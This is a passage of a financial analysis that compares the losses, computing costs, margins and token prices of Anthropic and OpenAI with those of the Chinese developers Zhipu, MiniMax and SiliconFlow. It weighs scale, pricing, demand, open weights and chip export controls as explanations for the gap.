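The figures are not perfectly comparable, because an operating loss leaves out interest and investment income, which the Chinese figures include, and Anthropic reports under American accounting rules. Before the prospectus came out, Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned that Anthropic's "gross" accounting inflates its revenue compared with some competitors'. If a cloud company sells $100 of model access and keeps $20, gross accounting records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense, while net accounting records $80 of revenue. The choice of method changes the loss ratio somewhat, but not enough to explain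 the gap between 0.04 and 2.1.

#### Computing costs and gross margin

The closest comparison of computing costs is for the first nine months of 2025, which MiniMax's and Anthropic's prospectuses both cover. MiniMax spent $3.38 on computing for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic spent $1.72. Both figures include the cost of training models and serving customers.

By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing had fallen to 55 cents per dollar of revenue. MiniMax spent about $2.80, if computing made up the same share of its research and direct costs as before. Zhipu spent about 2.4 yuan per yuan of revenue on the direct costs of its cloud service and on research costs other than staff. Most of that was presumably computing.

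Gross margins are harder to compare because Anthropic's computing expense combines the cost of answering requests with the cost of training. Sacra warns that this expense doesn't establish a gross margin, but it does give a rough lower limit. Even if all of it had gone to serving customers, 45% of Anthropic's revenue would have remained in the first half of 2026, before other direct costs such as commissions. Zhipu's gross margin was 26.4% and MiniMax's was 17.9%, both excluding training costs. PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this was too low, since 52% of that quarter's revenue remained after all computing costs.

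Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The third quarter also included about $2 billion of charges for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

Anthropic's future bills are a bigger concern. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).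 If sales stopped growing, Anthropic's ratio of losses to revenue could quickly resemble the Chinese companies'.

#### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, filed for its own listing on 8 June 2026, according to PitchBook, but its accounts do not appear to have been public by early December, so this comparison uses press reports about an earlier period. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that in the first half of that year OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion, an operating loss of $7.8 billion and a net loss of $13.5 billion.

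OpenAI had a net loss of about $3.10 per dollar of revenue, compared with $12.40 at Zhipu and $13.20 at MiniMax in the same six months. Its operating loss was about $1.80 per dollar of revenue, close to Anthropic's for 2025. Both American developers lost a lot of money in 2025, but far less relative to revenue than the two Chinese developers.

### Why the Chinese companies lose more per dollar

#### Scale

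The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many customers later use it, so a developer with more revenue can spend a smaller share of it on training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 115 times Zhipu's, but its entire computing bill was only about 29 times Zhipu's research budget.

Anthropic's history supports this explanation. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, and it went from an operating loss of about $1.7 billion to a profit. Zhipu's loss per yuan of revenue also fell steeply as its revenue grew.

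But scale is partly a result of other differences. Anthropic became large because customers were willing to pay for its models, so scale explains why its losses are lower relative to revenue, but not why it earned that revenue.

#### Prices

Anthropic charges far more for its tokens. Sonnet 5.5, which it sells for faster and cheaper tasks, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50.

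SiliconFlow's accounts give a rough idea of prices at the cheap end of the Chinese market. Its platform handled an average of 47.8 billion tokens a day in December 2024 and 163.1 billion a day in December 2025. If daily use stayed between those levels throughout 2025, SiliconFlow earned between 0.5 and 1.7 yuan (7 to 23 US cents) in cloud revenue per million tokens. Comparing these figures with Anthropic's exaggerates the price difference, because they include tokens that SiliconFlow gave away and models much weaker than Anthropic's.

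If Anthropic had charged about two thirds less in the first half of 2026, with the same use and the same costs, its loss would have risen from 4 cents per dollar of revenue to $2.10, matching Zhipu's. Lower prices could therefore account for the whole gap if Chinese developers charge about a third as much for work that costs the same to supply, but the accounts don't show whether they do.

Cheaper tokens can attract more use, but not always enough to make up for the lower price. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

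#### Willingness to pay for software in China

A common explanation is that Chinese companies are reluctant to pay for software. The small size of the market is consistent with this. Chinese institutions spent about $650 million on language models in 2024, while Anthropic's revenue alone was seven times that in 2025. However, the market was growing quickly, so comparing different years considerably overstates the gap.

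Comparing MiniMax with Zhipu partly tests whether Chinese customers are the main cause of the losses, because MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad. If they were, MiniMax should lose less per dollar of revenue than Zhipu. It did in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 it lost more per dollar than Zhipu, even though 60.8% of its sales were still outside mainland China. Access to foreign customers is therefore not enough to keep losses down.

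Some Chinese organisations also pay well for software they install themselves. SiliconFlow's 20 customers for such software paid an average of 1.3 million yuan in 2025, and the company kept 82.5% of this revenue after direct costs. The sample is small, but it suggests that reluctance to pay varies with the product.

#### Free model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, customers can run the model themselves or pay a cheaper host. Chinese developers cannot be losing much revenue directly to SiliconFlow, one such host, because its entire cloud revenue in 2025 was less than a sixth of Zhipu's.

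The effect on prices is probably larger. A host has no training costs to recover, so competition between hosts should push the price of a free model towards the cost of computing. SiliconFlow sold below that cost, using money from investors that include Zhipu and Alibaba. Alibaba is its largest institutional investor, with a 7.42% stake.

Developers can still earn money from models whose weights are free. Zhipu's cloud revenue grew 28-fold in the year to mid-2026 while several of its models were free to download. Many customers evidently prefer to buy from the developer, perhaps for reliability or early access to new models.

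#### Access to chips

American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and less efficient chips raise the cost of each token and training run. But the controls do not seem to be the main reason for the losses. MiniMax lost more per dollar of revenue than Zhipu in the first half of 2026, even though MiniMax reports no material effect from the controls and Zhipu is on the US Entity List.

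SiliconFlow rents both foreign and Chinese chips and says the supply of foreign chips is not a critical bottleneck. KrASIA's *Surging users, widening losses, and leased compute* reports that SiliconFlow was apparently the first platform to run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on Chinese chips for paying customers. Its losses came from renting more capacity than it could sell, so better chips would not have prevented them.

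Anthropic was also short of computing power, even though it can buy the best American chips. It spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, which it gives as the main reason its margin fell. Chip controls may do more harm by limiting the quality of models than by raising costs. A developer that can't train as large a model has to charge less for it, and that loss would show up in its accounts as low revenue.
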